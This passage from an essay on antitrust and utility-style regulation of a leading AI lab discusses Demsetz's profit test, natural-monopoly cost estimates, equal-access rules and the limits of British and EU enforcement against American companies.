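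These proposals failed partly because economists stopped believing their premise. Supporters had argued that when a few firms dominate an industry, they can keep prices high without agreeing to. In 1973 Harold Demsetz pointed out that if this were true, small firms in the same industries should also earn high profits, because they would benefit from the same prices. He found that only the large ones did, which suggested they were more efficient. Big companies also lobbied against the bills, and by the late 1970s imports were weakening American steel and car makers without legislation. William Baxter, who had signed the Neal report, later changed his mind, and in 1982, as a Justice Department official, he dropped the IBM case.

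Demsetz's test would be useful for AI. If the leader's market power kept prices high, its followers should also be earning good profits. If only the leader earned good profits, its advantage would more likely come from better models. That finding would weaken the case that the leader overcharges customers, but would not show that anyone could catch up.

Congress's AI bills of 2025 and 2026 have mostly concerned safety rather than market power, and none appears to revive Hart's approach. The nearest may be the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to submit to federal testing, and the Energy Department to draw up options for overseeing superintelligence, including nationalisation. Because the bill is triggered by danger, it could apply to a leader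 that had broken no law, but it is not meant to help followers compete.

### Regulating the leader like a utility

Some scholars would regulate AI companies instead of breaking them up. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman treat AI as a stack of industries, with chips at the bottom, then cloud computing, models and applications. They borrow tools from the law on railways, telephones and electricity. Companies might have to stay out of neighbouring layers, serve all customers on equal terms, or accept price limits. The government could also offer its own services, such as computing power, as a public option. None of these measures would depend on a finding of wrongdoing, but most would need new legislation.

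Advocates of early government intervention argue, in Goldstein and Salib's summary, that delay would ignore harm that is already occurring and leave regulators facing the opposition of a fully established monopolist. Goldstein and Salib reply that the firms behind the leader will probably keep the market competitive without such intervention.

They disagree partly about costs. An industry is a natural monopoly if one company can supply the whole market more cheaply than two could. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a leading model might cost about $1 billion to train and about $5 billion to run for its users. One company serving everyone would then spend $6 billion. Two companies that each trained a model and served half the users would together spend $7 billion, about 17 per cent more, a modest extra cost for having competition.

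But those figures leave out the research that comes before the final training run. In 2024, final runs took only an estimated tenth of OpenAI's research compute. If the whole research bill were therefore $10 billion, one company would spend $15 billion and two would together spend $25 billion, or two-thirds more. On these rough numbers AI looks much more like a natural monopoly, and automated research could make it even more like one if labs spent ever more on agents and experiments before selling anything. Some of the second $10 billion would still be useful, though, because the two labs would probably try different ideas.

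Another objection is that rules outlast the monopolies they were written for. Goldstein and Salib note that trucks wore away the railways' cost advantage, and they quote a textbook complaint that regulation "often fails to 'disappear' when the natural monopoly does". The CMA found that most of the remedies it reviewed had become redundant, which gives the complaint some support.

The largest problem with using utility regulation against a lead that came from internal research is that a utility regulator normally controls what a company sells. It could cap the price of the leader's coding agent, which would reduce the revenue available for chips and might slow the lead's growth a little. But the lab could respond by selling less and keeping more computing power for research. The traditional method of setting prices could even widen the lead. American regulators have often let a utility earn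 a fixed return on the capital it invests, and Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in 1962 that this encourages a company to buy more equipment than it needs. An AI lab regulated this way would be rewarded for building more data centres.

An equal-treatment rule would work better, provided it covered the lab's research staff as well as its product teams. The leading lab would then have to offer trailing labs whatever model its researchers used. This would have the same effect as an access order in an antitrust case, but without proof of a violation. It would also bring the same problems of pricing, security and supervision.

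### Applying these laws to an American lab

Most of the leading labs are American, while the no-fault laws in force belong to other countries. This is not much of an obstacle to jurisdiction on paper, because the British and European laws apply to foreign companies whose services affect local markets. Authorities have also used similar powers against American companies. In 2021 the CMA ordered Meta to sell Giphy, a library of animated images, although both companies were American. Meta sold the whole business in 2023 for $53 million, far less than it had paid.

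Meta obeyed because it had a large business in Britain. A lab also earns money in Europe, and both the DMA and the British law allow fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, which would hurt it. But a lab whose lead depended on an internal model could refuse to hand the model over and withdraw its products from the country. It would lose revenue, and the country would lose access to the best models on sale. Companies have already withheld products for smaller reasons. In 2024 Apple delayed several AI features in the EU and blamed the DMA.

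The American government could also forbid a lab to comply with a foreign order to share its model weights. Britain's Protection of Trading Interests Act of 1980, passed with American antitrust cases in mind, allowed ministers to prohibit British companies from obeying foreign orders that threatened Britain's trade. The American government could act more easily through export controls. A rule of January 2025 would have required licences to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply, but could bring back something similar in response to a foreign order.

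The Trump administration has been hostile even to milder measures. The DMA has angered the president and complicated trade talks with the EU, according to The Business Times. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative named European companies that could face restrictions in retaliation for EU digital rules. One was Mistral, a trailing French lab that a European order against an American leader might be meant to help.

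These threats have not stopped the Commission. In 2026 it fined Google, ordered it to open Android and share search data, and moved towards designating Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses. All of these actions concern services that the companies sell in Europe, where the Commission can check compliance and punish a refusal. A European or British authority could probably also set the terms on which an American lab sells its models there. Without the US government's cooperation, it would have little chance of breaking up the lab or getting access to a model that runs only on servers in the United States.
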